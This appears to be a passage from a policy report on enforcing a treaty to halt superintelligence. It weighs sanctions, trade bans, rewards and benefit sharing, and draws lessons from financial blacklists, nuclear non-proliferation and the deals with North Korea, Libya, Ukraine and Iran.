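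Lagarda and Verastegui also found that only 40–70% of the lost money returns after a country leaves the list, probably because banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have cut. This partial recovery makes a first listing more frightening but gives a country already listed less to gain from reform.

Political influence limits which countries the FATF lists. Ukraine has asked it for years to blacklist Russia. The FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023, but Russia was on neither list in 2026. The FATF decides by consensus, so a few members with close ties to a country can protect it.

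### Refusing AI services, cloud contracts and investment

A treaty to halt superintelligence could use each of these methods against non-parties. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which wrote the MIRI draft, suggests that members ban imports of AI services from non-parties. Otherwise, foreign companies that spend nothing on safety and monitoring could undercut those that do. Members could also stop their companies from renting data centres in non-parties, and their banks and investment funds from financing new ones there. The draft already forbids people in member states from funding, hosting or equipping banned research anywhere in the world.

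A ban on AI services would be fairly easy to apply to open sales, because cloud companies, app stores and payment firms could refuse to handle them. It would be much harder to apply to what customers make with the services. The ozone negotiators had the same problem with goods made using CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFCs. Experts decided that a ban on such goods was impracticable, and the parties never adopted it. Customs officers would find it even harder to tell which foreign model a developer used to help write a piece of software. Members also could not stop a model's makers from offering it as a free download, because there would be no sale to refuse.

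A trade ban would also hurt the members imposing it, a problem Nordhaus's club avoids. A small tariff can benefit the countries that impose it, because it brings in revenue and pushes foreign sellers to lower their prices. A ban on better or cheaper AI has neither benefit. If models built outside the halt kept improving, companies in member states would want them more each year and would lobby for exceptions.

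Limits on cloud contracts and investment look easier to enforce. A large data centre costs billions of dollars, takes years to build and usually needs lenders, insurers and long-term customers. If an international body published a list of countries that did not register chips or control large training runs, many of these firms would probably avoid projects there even if their governments did not order them to. The list would need clear criteria, such as whether a country had a chip register and let inspectors check it. It should also exempt countries outside the treaty that meet its rules, as the ozone treaty does. Taiwan would need such an exemption because few governments recognise it, which keeps it out of most treaties.

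These measures should work well on states that want AI for economic reasons. The United Arab Emirates, for example, needs foreign customers for the data centres it is building. It has also responded to being listed before. The FATF put it on the grey list in 2022, and it tightened its controls and got off the list two years later. France, Canada and India have AI companies that hope to sell abroad. If the United States, China and the European Union all joined a halt and refused AI from non-parties, a company outside the treaty would lose access to about 60% of the world economy. A government outside the treaty would then have little reason to shelter developers that had fled it.

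The same measures would do little against a government that wants superintelligence for power. In the example with ten countries, an outsider loses at most 9 in trade, which happens when everyone else has joined. If it thinks superintelligence is worth more than 9, it will stay out however many others join. A military project needs no foreign customers, and a government can pay for it out of taxes. The MIRI Technical Governance Team concedes that a state may race to build superintelligence if it believes it can finish before others stop it. Trade measures might still slow such a project by shrinking the industry around it, but stopping it would take other measures.

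WTO-style retaliation would suit minor breaches by members, such as late reports on chip sales. A member that lost income because another broke the rules could recover some of it, and the fixed limit on retaliation would keep the dispute from escalating. For a forbidden training run, a penalty equal to the trade lost would be far too small. A government might accept the penalty and continue, as the European Union did over beef.

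The 22 countries that called for human control of AI in September 2026, including Finland and Norway, could not start a boycott by themselves, because they would lose more than the companies they refused to buy from. The treaty should therefore take effect only once its members include most of the world's AI customers and chipmakers, much as the ozone treaty waited for countries that accounted for two-thirds of the consumption of the chemicals it controlled. In practice, the United States would have to join. If it stayed out, a ban on American AI would cut members off from services that many of their companies already rely on, and the US government would probably respond with tariffs.

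## Aid, technology and security guarantees as rewards

A reward can deter cheating if a state loses it when other members stop its cheating. Unlike a heavier penalty, a reward can also make honest states more willing to join the treaty. In the earlier example, where members had a 50% chance of stopping a cheat in time, no penalty could deter cheating without keeping states out. If the other members add a reward that raises the value of membership from 20 to 23, penalties between about 86 and 100 deter cheating and keep no one out. The reward could be technology, military protection or money, all of which governments have tried in other fields.

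### Why a successful promise is expensive

A government has to keep a promise that works, but a threat that works costs it almost nothing because it doesn't have to carry the threat out. The political scientist David Baldwin drew this contrast in *The Power of Positive Sanctions* (1971) and traced its effects. For example, a government that makes a threat larger than necessary usually loses nothing, while one that promises too much wastes money.

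Suppose five of 100 countries would start a forbidden project if left alone. A reward of $1 billion a year for every country that holds back costs $100 billion a year, or $20 billion for each country whose conduct it changes. A threat of sanctions costs nothing if those five countries believe it. Baldwin concluded that penalties suit rules that most people would obey anyway, such as laws against theft, and that rewards make more sense when refusal is likely. On that reasoning, treaty members should rely on threats to deter most countries and save large rewards for the few with strong reasons to refuse.

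Paying only the difficult countries invites extortion. Baldwin noted that a reputation for buying off opponents gives others a reason to become opponents. Phillips's doctoral thesis, *Securing guarantees*, describes how a country can win a stronger commitment from a great power by starting a nuclear programme. *Give peace a (second) chance* (2018) presents a related theoretical model in which other states make a deal to stop a nuclear programme only if a damaging conflict would otherwise follow. A government that wanted payment for giving up AI work would therefore have a reason to begin some. The treaty could weaken that incentive by paying all members under the same formula, based on each member's chips and sales before negotiations began.

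Rewards reduce the need for inspectors because a government that wants a reward has a reason to produce evidence that it complied, whereas one that only fears punishment has a reason to hide its activities. Some inspection is still needed because, as Baldwin cautioned, the evidence could be false.

Baldwin also argued that an offer counts as a reward only if it improves on what the recipient expected. An employee who expected a $200 bonus and gets $100 feels punished. The chip sales in the MIRI draft would therefore be a reward for China but not for most other countries. Baldwin offered all these points as hypotheses for others to test.

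### Nuclear technology in return for restraint

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is the best-known attempt to reward countries for giving up a dangerous technology. Members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire any, and they accept inspections. In return, Article IV recognises their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to exchange equipment, materials and knowledge. The five members with recognised nuclear arsenals also promise to pursue disarmament. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which carries out the inspections, gives countries technical help with civil nuclear work.

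Offering civil nuclear technology as a reward is risky because it overlaps with military technology. A power reactor produces plutonium as a by-product, and a plant that enriches uranium for fuel can enrich it further for a bomb. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use.

Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, tested whether this was a general pattern, using more than 2,000 bilateral civil nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to build a bomb, especially if they faced a military threat. Even training scientists or supplying research reactors raised the risk. Brown and Kaplow (2014), in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, found that countries receiving help with the nuclear fuel cycle from the IAEA were more likely to pursue weapons.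 Gartzke and Kroenig, in their introduction to the same journal issue, listed this among the counterintuitive findings, because the agency exists partly to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons.

Part of the link between nuclear aid and proliferation may come from which countries received help. In *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (2009), Fuhrmann found very little evidence that suppliers chose recipients to prevent proliferation. They mostly helped their allies, the enemies of their enemies and, if they were democracies themselves, other democracies. A country that a great power helps because they share an enemy probably has more reason than most to want a bomb, with or without the aid.

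Nicholas Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) compared countries year by year from 1954 to 2000 to examine whether nuclear power programs lead to weapons proliferation.

| | Annual chance of starting a weapons programme |
|---|---|
| Power reactor operating | 0.17% |
| No power reactor operating | 0.25% |
| Power reactor operating or under construction | 0.51% |
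| No power reactor operating or under construction | 0.20% |

These percentages imply only about 15 new weapons programmes, so a single case can shift them noticeably. Miller ran nine statistical models, most of which controlled for other influences such as wealth and industry, and none showed a clear effect in either direction. Among countries that pursued weapons, four of the nine with a nuclear energy programme got them, compared with three of the eight without one.

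Miller argues that nuclear power makes a bomb technically easier but politically harder. Foreign suppliers, inspectors and intelligence agencies watch a country that is building reactors. Sanctions also hurt such a country more, because few countries make reactor fuel. When Miller wrote, 31 countries had nuclear power, but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor. After Israel bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981, Iraq developed ways to enrich uranium largely in secret and without a power programme. American intelligence underestimated the effort, partly because analysts assumed that Iraq would need to buy a reactor first.

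Fuhrmann and Miller could both be right, because Fuhrmann counted agreements and Miller counted power reactors. More than 20 countries in Fuhrmann's data signed an agreement on nuclear power but never began to build a power reactor. Trained scientists and research equipment stay useful to a country after a supplier cuts it off, but a power station needs more fuel. Hymans (2011) also questions the danger of civil aid, arguing that it may often hold back weapons work in developing countries. In *Signing Away the Bomb* (2022), Kaplow describes the non-proliferation system as a whole as a surprising success, even though he had found that one of its rewards carried a risk.

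Suppliers can design the reward to limit the risk. In 2009 the United States agreed to civil nuclear cooperation with the United Arab Emirates on condition that the Emirates would not make their own nuclear fuel, and a later agreement with Taiwan had the same condition, as Cleary describes. The Emirates got power stations but not the fuel-making plants that would bring them close to a bomb. American officials have been reluctant to demand this condition of every country. One senior diplomat disliked the name "gold standard" for it because that implied the other agreements were worse.

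### Protection in place of weapons

Many governments that wanted nuclear weapons were afraid of being attacked. A powerful ally can reduce that fear by promising to defend them, and the promise does not help them build a bomb. *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation* (Bleek and Lorber, 2013) combined statistics on many countries with a case study of South Korea, and found that countries with such guarantees were significantly less likely to seek nuclear weapons. Dan Reiter compared several kinds of commitment in a 2014 study and found the clearest effect where the protector had stationed its own nuclear weapons on the ally's territory.

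The effect of security guarantees on nuclear proliferation is hard to estimate from statistics. Great powers tend to protect countries in danger, which also have the most reason to want a bomb, so simply comparing countries with and without guarantees may understate the benefit. But a great power may refuse to protect a government set on getting a bomb, which would make guarantees look more effective than they are.

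The state receiving a security guarantee also has to believe it. *In the Shadow of the Umbrella* (Ladha, 2017) studies Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, which all had American guarantees during the Cold War but still moved some way towards nuclear weapons. South Korea began its programme while American troops were leaving.

Gene Gerzhoy argued in 2015 that a security guarantee works best when combined with a threat to withdraw it. A frightened ally may want both the protection and its own nuclear weapons, in case the protector changes its mind. West Germany was in this position in the 1960s and, in Gerzhoy's account, gave up its nuclear ambitions because the United States made clear that it could otherwise lose American protection. The threat works only on an ally with no other source of protection, and it can backfire, because an ally that begins to expect abandonment has more reason to arm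 itself.

Under a halt, the United States could make its protection of South Korea or Poland conditional on their compliance, and China could do the same with Pakistan. Members could also promise to share intelligence with any country that a violator threatened, or to help defend it against cyberattack. None of this would shorten anyone's breakout time. But governments would have reason to doubt such promises, because Russia invaded Ukraine despite the security assurances Ukraine received when it gave up its Soviet nuclear weapons. Guarantees would also offer less to the United States and China, which have no stronger ally to protect them. And a guarantee might be worthless once a violator had completed a superintelligence, so it would have to include help in stopping the project before then.

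### Paying those who lose most

Suppose a halt would cost a chipmaking country $10 billion a year in lost sales and would be worth $30 billion a year to the other members. Any annual payment between those two figures from the other members to the chipmaking country would leave both sides better off. This is an application of the Coase theorem, which holds that people who can bargain freely and know each other's costs will reach an efficient arrangement.

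Governments rarely know each other's costs. The chipmaking country could claim that it would lose $25 billion, and the others would have to overpay or risk losing the deal. Threats have the same problem, because members cannot tell whether a country that resists is bluffing or would find compliance ruinous. Eaton and Engers, in *Threats and Promises*, a study of how governments influence environmental policy abroad, show that hidden costs can make both methods expensive. Payments for a halt would be easiest to settle where accountants can check the loss, as they can with a large chip company's published sales, but nobody can audit what a country's military expects to gain from superintelligence.

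Payments have the same limit as economic sanctions. Kimberly Ann Elliott, one of Hufbauer's co-authors, points out that economic promises fail when rulers would lose power or endanger national security by complying. Payments should therefore work better on the Netherlands, which would lose exports, than on a government that wants superintelligence to dominate its neighbours.

Poorer countries would need help paying for the staff and equipment that chip registers and inspections require. The MIRI Technical Governance Team warns that these costs would be large relative to small economies. It suggests that rich members share the costs and provide technical help, and that the United States and China set up much of the monitoring before smaller countries join. Such aid would resemble the ozone treaty's Multilateral Fund. It is probably the cheapest reward available, and it would also improve verification.

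### What the members of a halt could share

Other treaty bodies already attract members with benefits of this kind. The IAEA supports nuclear energy, and the organisation that enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention supports peaceful chemistry. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) suggests that an AI agreement could similarly share safe applications of AI.

In 2024, the legal researcher Cullen O'Keefe proposed "Chips for Peace", an AI version of the nuclear bargain. The name recalls Atoms for Peace, the civil nuclear aid programme that US President Dwight Eisenhower announced in 1953. Countries in O'Keefe's alliance would commit to developing AI safely, share its benefits and keep the riskiest models from spreading to outsiders. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) had already proposed a "Frontier AI Collaborative" to develop or acquire advanced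 AI and distribute it to countries that lacked it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists several plans for joint international laboratories.

These proposals assume that somebody keeps building more capable AI. A halt would forbid the most attractive thing they offer. The nuclear bargain avoided this problem because a country could have nuclear electricity without nuclear bombs. But an AI model that could design better medicines than any scientist might be the system that the treaty was meant to prevent.

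The remaining reward is the AI that members may still use. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, divides the ways of sharing AI's benefits into resources for building AI, access to finished systems, and money. For a halt, the important difference between them is how they affect breakout time.

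Chips are the riskiest reward to give, because a government could expel the inspectors monitoring them and keep the chips. At 2025 prices, 1,000 H100s cost about $30 million, a modest amount for an aid programme. If they ran at the speed assumed earlier, they could reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in 12 days and ten times that in four months. Courses in how to train large models carry a similar risk, because people keep what they learn. This parallels Fuhrmann's finding about training nuclear scientists.

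Even a small loss of warning time could cancel the benefit of a reward. In the example at the start of this section, a reward of 3 made the treaty workable when members had a 50% chance of stopping a cheat. If that reward also helped cheats finish sooner and cut the chance of stopping them to 45%, the smallest penalty that deters cheating would rise to about 112. States stop joining when the penalty reaches 100, so the treaty would fail again.

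Members could instead let a country use chips that stay in someone else's data centre. Dennis and colleagues note that providers can grant, adjust or withdraw this kind of access, and could classify customers' activity to spot the training of a risky model. Some cloud services rent out the hardware almost directly, so customers can run whatever software they like, while others offer only prepared tools for building applications. The prepared tools would be safer under a halt. A hospital in Ghana could use them to read X-rays without giving the government much help in training a large model.

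Narrow scientific models are another possible reward. AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, took far less than 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and biologists everywhere use it. Members could build more such models together and share them, although some biological models would need restrictions because they could help people make weapons. Sharing medicines from this research would be even safer than sharing the models.

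| Reward | Can the other members withdraw it? | Effect on breakout time |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips in the recipient's territory | Only by seizing or disabling them | Shortens it |
| Training in how to build large models | No | Shortens it |
| Supervised use of chips in another member's data centre | Yes, at once | Small if the host checks the work |
| Online use of existing general models | Yes, at once | Small if the provider blocks AI research |
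| Medicines and narrow scientific models | Only future ones | Little or none |
| Money for inspections and lost sales | Only future payments | None, if the recipient can't buy unregistered chips |
| Security guarantee | Yes | None |

The rewards that are safest for donors are often less attractive to recipients. A country that runs its hospitals on someone else's computers is vulnerable if the owner cuts off access. Dennis and colleagues warn that a broken promise could leave recipients more vulnerable than if they had never relied on it, and that powerful states could use the benefits to extract unrelated concessions. A treaty could ease these fears by spreading each country's access across data centres in several member states, and by letting those states suspend access only after a formal finding of a breach.

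Sharing technology can also intensify a race. Dennis and colleagues cite a model in which a country that was too far behind to compete receives technology, closes part of the gap and decides to race. Sharing the winner's profits has the opposite effect, because countries then lose less by not winning.

Donors may not give the rewards to the countries that comply best. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) argues that rivalry between the United States and China strongly influences how AI's benefits spread. In July 2025, Trump ordered officials to promote exports of complete packages of American AI, from chips to applications, so that other countries would not depend on rivals' technology. If both governments already court the same countries with AI, those countries will expect the benefits without joining a halt. Offering them the same benefits for joining would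 then no longer be a reward by Baldwin's definition.

### A smaller pool to share

Many plans for sharing the benefits of AI depend on enormous future profits. Under the Windfall Clause, which O'Keefe and colleagues proposed before the current boom, an AI company would promise to give away part of its profits above a very high threshold. If that threshold were 1% of world output, the company would have to earn more than $1 trillion a year before it owed anything. A halt would make profits that large much less likely. A 5% share of an industry that grows from $100 billion to $1 trillion a year is eventually worth $50 billion a year. If a halt kept the industry at $200 billion, the same share would be worth $10 billion.

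Existing AI would keep growing in value for some time after a halt, because companies and public services have yet to adopt much of what it can do. The owners of the best models might even earn more from each customer, since nobody could lawfully train a better one. Governments could tax those profits to pay for rewards.

They might not keep paying. Dennis and colleagues report that only five of 31 wealthy countries exceeded the United Nations target for foreign aid in 2023. Companies' promises can be just as unreliable. OpenAI originally capped its investors' returns and assigned anything above the cap to a non-profit, but dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025. Poorer governments would have good reason to prefer a fixed sum, paid into a fund in advance, to a share of profits that they might never receive.

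If a halt works, it protects countries that refused to join as much as it protects members, so its greatest benefit, safety from a dangerous superintelligence, cannot serve as a reward for joining. Members can withhold only smaller benefits, such as computing time, medicines, money and military protection, and these have to be worth more to a government than its freedom to stay out.

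## Deals made and broken with North Korea, Libya, Ukraine and Iran

Before a government gives up something valuable, it has to judge whether the promises it gets in return will last. Between 1994 and 2015, North Korea, Ukraine, Libya and Iran each froze, limited or gave up nuclear work or weapons in return for such promises. North Korea cheated. The other three largely kept their commitments, though Iran stopped after the United States left the deal. Each was later attacked by a government on the other side of its deal.

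### North Korea

In the early 1990s American officials feared that North Korea was making plutonium for bombs at its Yongbyon site, and North Korea threatened to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under the *Agreed Framework* (1994), which Robert Gallucci and Kang Sok Ju signed for the two governments, concessions would follow a fixed order:

1. Within a month, North Korea would freeze its reactor, its plutonium plant and two larger reactors under construction, with inspectors watching.
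2. An American-led consortium would supply up to 500,000 tons of heavy oil a year and build two modern reactors, less suited to making bombs, by about 2003.
3. Before the key nuclear parts for those reactors arrived, North Korea would let inspectors examine all its past nuclear work.
4. It would finish dismantling its old plants only when the new reactors were complete.

North Korea therefore kept its old plants until the end and could restart them if the oil stopped.

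The freeze held, but the oil came late. The Clinton administration had told Congress to expect to pay $20–30 million a year and hoped that other countries would pay the rest, but most gave little. By July 1998 the consortium was $47 million in debt and had delivered only 152,000 tons with three months left in its delivery year, according to the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *KEDO and the Korean Agreed Nuclear Framework* (1998). North Korea began maintenance on its plutonium plant and warned of "unpredictably serious" consequences. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1999) found that deliveries then became more regular. All the oil up to July 1999 had cost about $222 million, so the United States had put the freeze at risk over a fairly small sum.

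The reactors were further behind. Workers poured the first concrete in August 2002, and the first reactor could not have run before 2008. American officials wanted inspectors to start early because checking North Korea's past work would take several years, but North Korea refused. NEI Magazine's *Another KEDO delay* reported that the heavy nuclear parts would be ready by the end of 2003 but could not leave South Korea until the inspectors had finished.

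American intelligence found that North Korea was also cheating by secretly seeking the means to enrich uranium, a second route to a bomb. After American officials confronted it in October 2002, the agreement collapsed within three months. The consortium stopped oil shipments in November, and North Korea expelled the inspectors on 31 December. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty the next day. The treaty requires three months' notice, but North Korea argued that it had already served all but one day in 1993, before suspending an earlier withdrawal. A state could evade the twelve months' notice in the MIRI draft just as easily if the text did not rule out such arguments.

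Some American officials had wanted the deal to end. John Bolton, then in charge of arms control at the State Department, later called the intelligence "the hammer I had been looking for", according to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance*. That report also cites an estimate by Thomas Hubbard, a former American ambassador to South Korea, that without the agreement North Korea could have had as many as 100 nuclear weapons by 2003. Nobody can check that figure, but the freeze stopped plutonium production at Yongbyon for eight years.

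North Korea tested a bomb in 2006, and the UN Security Council imposed sanctions. The next deal, in 2007, was split into smaller steps. North Korea would shut Yongbyon in return for 50,000 tons of oil, then disable it and declare its nuclear work in return for aid worth another 950,000 tons. It completed most of the disabling work and blew up a cooling tower, but it would not accept written rules for inspection. By the end of 2009 it had extracted more plutonium. At a summit in Hanoi in 2019, Kim Jong Un offered to dismantle Yongbyon if the United States agreed to lift most UN sanctions. Trump wanted more disarmament first, and the talks ended without a deal.

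Enforcement has since weakened. A UN panel of experts used to report on how North Korea evaded sanctions, but the Security Council had to renew its mandate every year. In March 2024 Russia, which was by then using North Korean shells in Ukraine, vetoed the renewal (United Nations, *Security Council Fails to Extend Mandate for Expert Panel Assisting Sanctions Committee*). *Russia Ends North Korean Sanctions Panel* (Davenport, 2024) reports that the United States said it would look for another way to monitor the sanctions. Eleven countries set up their own monitoring team that autumn, without UN authority. The sanctions remain in force, but one permanent member's veto ended the UN's main means of tracking violations.

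### Libya

Libya made its concessions in stages. The United States and Britain offered to end its isolation if it handed over two suspects in the 1988 bombing of a Pan Am airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland, compensated the victims' families and gave up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. Libya surrendered the suspects in April 1999, and the UN suspended sanctions. In August 2003 Libya agreed to pay $2.7 billion in compensation, and the UN lifted the sanctions permanently. On 19 December 2003 Muammar Gaddafi agreed to give up the weapons programmes. American aircraft flew the most sensitive nuclear equipment to Tennessee the next month, and the United States lifted most of its own sanctions during 2004.

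American officials disagreed about what had persuaded Gaddafi to give up Libya's weapons programmes. Vice President Dick Cheney credited the invasion of Iraq and pointed out that Gaddafi came forward days after American soldiers captured Saddam Hussein. Martin Indyk, who had led secret talks with Libya for the Clinton administration, replied that Libya had offered to end the programmes in May 1999, almost four years before the invasion.

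Jentleson and Whytock, in *Who "Won" Libya?*, compare three periods of American policy to test explanations for why Libya gave up its weapons programmes. In the 1980s President Ronald Reagan combined American sanctions with air strikes and hostility to the regime itself. Libya did not yield, and the strikes may have provoked the Lockerbie bombing. In the 1990s the UN also imposed sanctions, and Libya moderated some of its conduct but kept its weapons programmes. It gave them up only after 1999, when pressure came with direct talks and matching concessions.

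Sanctions mattered because Libya's oil industry ran on American equipment. The head of the national oil company said in 1999 that his staff were searching junkyards for parts. Intelligence mattered too, because in October 2003 American and allied officials stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, which showed Gaddafi how much they knew. He had ordered parts for 10,000 centrifuges in 2000, while his envoys were talking to the Americans. Jentleson and Whytock conclude that the threat of force contributed but was probably not the most important factor. Libya's history cannot settle the question, because its economy and internal politics changed over the same years. But the failure of bombing in the 1980s is evidence that fear alone was not enough.

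Gaddafi repeatedly asked the American and British governments for assurances that they would not try to overthrow him, and they gave him those assurances. Jentleson and Whytock call them "absolutely crucial". In 2011 Libyans rose against him, and his army advanced on the rebels. The UN Security Council authorised force to protect civilians, and American, British and French aircraft helped the rebels win. Rebel fighters killed him that October. Western governments were responding to his attacks on Libyans, and his nuclear programme had never been close to producing a bomb. Other governments could still see that he was overthrown and killed after giving up the programme.

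North Korea publicly drew that conclusion. American officials had held up Libya as an example to North Korea (Council on Foreign Relations, *Libya Model and What's Next*, 2011), but a North Korean spokesman now called Libya's disarmament "an invasion tactic" (PRI, 2011). When Bolton, by then Trump's national security adviser, proposed the same model in 2018, North Korea threatened to abandon talks. Trump answered that Kim would stay in power if he made a deal and could meet Libya's fate if he did not (Arms Control Association, *‘Libya Model’ Upsets Summit Planning*). This was poor reassurance, because Gaddafi had made a deal before he fell. North Korea had already tested two bombs by then, so Gaddafi's death was not its original reason for building them, but it was another reason to keep them.

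### Ukraine

When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, about 1,900 of its long-range nuclear warheads were in Ukraine. According to *The Trilateral Process* (Pifer, 2011), Ukraine wanted protection for its borders, payment for the uranium in the warheads, money to destroy the missiles and silos, and acceptable terms for doing so before it would give the warheads up. After a deal between Russia and Ukraine fell through in 1993, the United States joined the talks, and the three countries' presidents signed an agreement in January 1994.

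The material part of the bargain went well. Russia sent fuel for Ukrainian power stations as it received the warheads, so neither country had to deliver everything first. The United States paid through the Nunn-Lugar programme, which secured and dismantled Soviet weapons. It gave Ukraine $175 million to begin destroying its missile sites and Russia $60 million to start turning warhead uranium into fuel, according to the Wilson Center's *The Trilateral Process*. The last warhead left Ukraine by June 1996. Pifer lists the American money among the reasons for success, but thinks Washington's early fixation on the warheads may have raised their value as a bargaining chip.

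In the Budapest Memorandum, formally the *Memorandum on security assurances* (1994), Russia, Britain and the United States confirmed that they would respect Ukraine's borders and would not use force or economic coercion against it. They also promised to seek help from the Security Council if anyone attacked Ukraine with nuclear weapons or threatened to, and to consult if a question arose about these commitments. None of them promised to defend Ukraine. Russia could veto any Security Council action, and most of the promises repeated commitments that the three governments had already made, as Euromaidan Press' *The Budapest Memorandum* (2014) points out.

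Brookings' *Getting Rid of Nukes* notes that Russia put trade sanctions on Ukraine in 2013 to stop it signing an agreement with the European Union, and that Ukraine did not invoke the Budapest Memorandum. When Russia seized Crimea the next year, Ukraine asked for the consultations promised in the memorandum, but Russia refused to take part. In 2022 Russia launched a full-scale invasion. The United States and Britain sent weapons and imposed sanctions, though the memorandum required neither.

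Keeping the warheads might not have saved Ukraine. Russia controlled the launch codes, and Ukraine would have faced isolation while its economy was collapsing. But the deal still offers a lesson about timing for a treaty to halt superintelligence. The other parties delivered some benefits while Ukraine was still giving up its warheads. When Russia later broke a long-term promise, Ukraine had nothing left to withhold.

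### Iran

An opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002. The Security Council imposed sanctions from 2006, and Europe and the United States targeted Iranian oil and banks in 2012. The United States relied on secondary sanctions, which penalise third parties for dealing with a sanctioned party. A foreign bank that handled Iranian oil money could lose access to the American financial system. Iran's oil exports fell by more than half. In 2013 Iranians elected a president who had campaigned on ending the country's isolation, and serious talks followed. Sanctions were only part of the reason, because the United States also dropped its demand that Iran stop enriching uranium altogether. Iran had meanwhile installed about 19,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium.

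Under the 2015 deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China, Iran would:

- enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, enough for power stations but far below the roughly 90% used in bombs
- reduce its stock of enriched uranium by about 98%, to 300 kilograms
- enrich with only about 5,000 centrifuges and store most of the rest under the eyes of inspectors
- fill the core of its reactor at Arak with concrete
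- admit inspectors to more places.

The main limits would last 10 or 15 years. In return, Iran could sell its oil freely again and use tens of billions of dollars frozen abroad. Iran made the physical changes first. Inspectors confirmed them on 16 January 2016, and the other parties lifted or suspended their nuclear sanctions the same day.

Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018. He objected that it was too weak on enrichment and did not cover missiles or Iran's part in regional wars, but inspectors had found that Iran was complying, as Wasil and colleagues recount. European governments wanted to keep the deal, but their companies left Iran because secondary sanctions threatened their business in the United States. Iran stayed within the limits for another year, then exceeded them one after another. By 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%.

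The Iran deal's snapback rule addressed the risk that Iran would cheat after sanctions were lifted. Normally the Security Council must vote to impose sanctions, and any of its five permanent members can veto them. Under snapback, a party to the deal could complain of a serious breach, and the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that resolution, so Russia, for example, could not use its own veto to stop the old sanctions from returning.

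The United States tried to use snapback in 2020, but nearly all the other Council members rejected the attempt because the United States had already left the deal. Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback on 28 August 2025, seven weeks before the rule would have expired, citing Iran's enrichment. On 19 September only four of the Council's 15 members voted to keep the sanctions lifted, and the sanctions returned on 28 September.

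The legal rule restored the sanctions, as its drafters intended, but Russia and China declared them invalid, and China kept buying Iranian oil. Iran made no concession in response. It had stopped letting inspectors into the sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025, so other governments knew less about its nuclear programme than before.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and a ceasefire followed in April. In June Iran and the United States signed a memorandum on ending the war that gave them 60 days to agree on the nuclear programme and sanctions. The deadline passed on 17 August without a deal, according to Xinhua's *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks* (2026). The two governments were still negotiating on 9 November, according to Mostafa Salem's CNN report *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East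 remains on edge* (2026). Three days later Trump wrote that he did not need a deal because "we've got their money", and told Vice President JD Vance, who had just proposed direct talks, to concentrate on crime in American cities.

The day after that, the IAEA asked for urgent access to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where it had seen regular traffic. Iran is thought to keep its 60% enriched uranium there, Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026) reports. Iran and the United States are each waiting for the other to move first. In early December Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said that Iran did not trust the United States, which would have to meet seven demands or take steps to build confidence before detailed talks. He said the demands were those in the June memorandum and that some overlapped with American ones, according to People's Daily Online's *Iran's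 FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026).

### Who gives up what first

The main difficulty in all four cases is that the two halves of the bargain were not equally easy to undo.

| Country | What it gave up or froze | Could it reverse this? | What it was promised | Could the others reverse this? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea | Plutonium production | Yes, within months | Oil and two reactors | Yes, by ending deliveries |
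| Libya | Nuclear equipment and chemical weapons | Only with new suppliers | Trade and a pledge not to overthrow Gaddafi | Yes |
| Ukraine | All its warheads | No | Fuel, money and respect for its borders | Only the pledge on borders |
| Iran | Most of its uranium stock and much of its enrichment | Mostly, within a few years | Oil sales and banking | Yes, within months |

North Korea and Iran could restart their nuclear programs when their deals failed, which protected them but endangered everyone else. Ukraine and Libya depended on the goodwill of the other parties because they could not restart theirs.

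Exchanging chips for benefits in steps reduces the risk. Suppose a treaty offers a government benefits worth 100 for AI chips it values at 80. If it must hand over every chip first and believes the chance of receiving the benefits is r, its expected gain is 100r − 80, so it will refuse unless r is above 80%. If it instead hands over a tenth of the chips at a time and receives a tenth of the benefits after each delivery, it never risks more than 8, because it can stop the first time the benefits don't arrive. The other members have a reason to keep providing the benefits because they want the remaining chips.

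The incentive to pay ends when the last chips are delivered, so the final payment should arrive before them. Benefits that can be delivered in full, such as Ukraine's reactor fuel, suit this staged exchange better than benefits that must continue for decades. Iran received sanctions relief on schedule but lost it two years later. Steps also have to be hard to reverse, or they achieve little. North Korea blew up the cooling tower at Yongbyon in 2008 but kept the reactor, and was running it again in 2013.

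Restoring sanctions automatically protects the side that gives the benefits. Under a halt treaty, chip sales to a member could stop 30 days after a complaint unless the United States and China both voted to continue them. Neither could then use a veto to shield itself or a friend, as each can under the MIRI draft. But either could cut off an honest member by making a false complaint. That would raise f, the chance of wrongful punishment in the earlier calculation, and make joining less attractive. Requiring a technical panel to find some evidence of a breach first would help, if neither power could block the panel.

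The member giving something up needs a matching protection. Iran's deal allowed it to stop observing the limits if sanctions returned, and Iran relied on this clause after 2018. A similar clause in a halt would be dangerous, because it would let a member train forbidden models over a dispute about money. Members could pay compensation in advance into a fund abroad, but even this is not entirely safe. In 2023 the United States let Iran move $6 billion of its own money to Qatar for food and medicine. Within weeks, after Hamas attacked Israel, the United States and Qatar agreed to block it.

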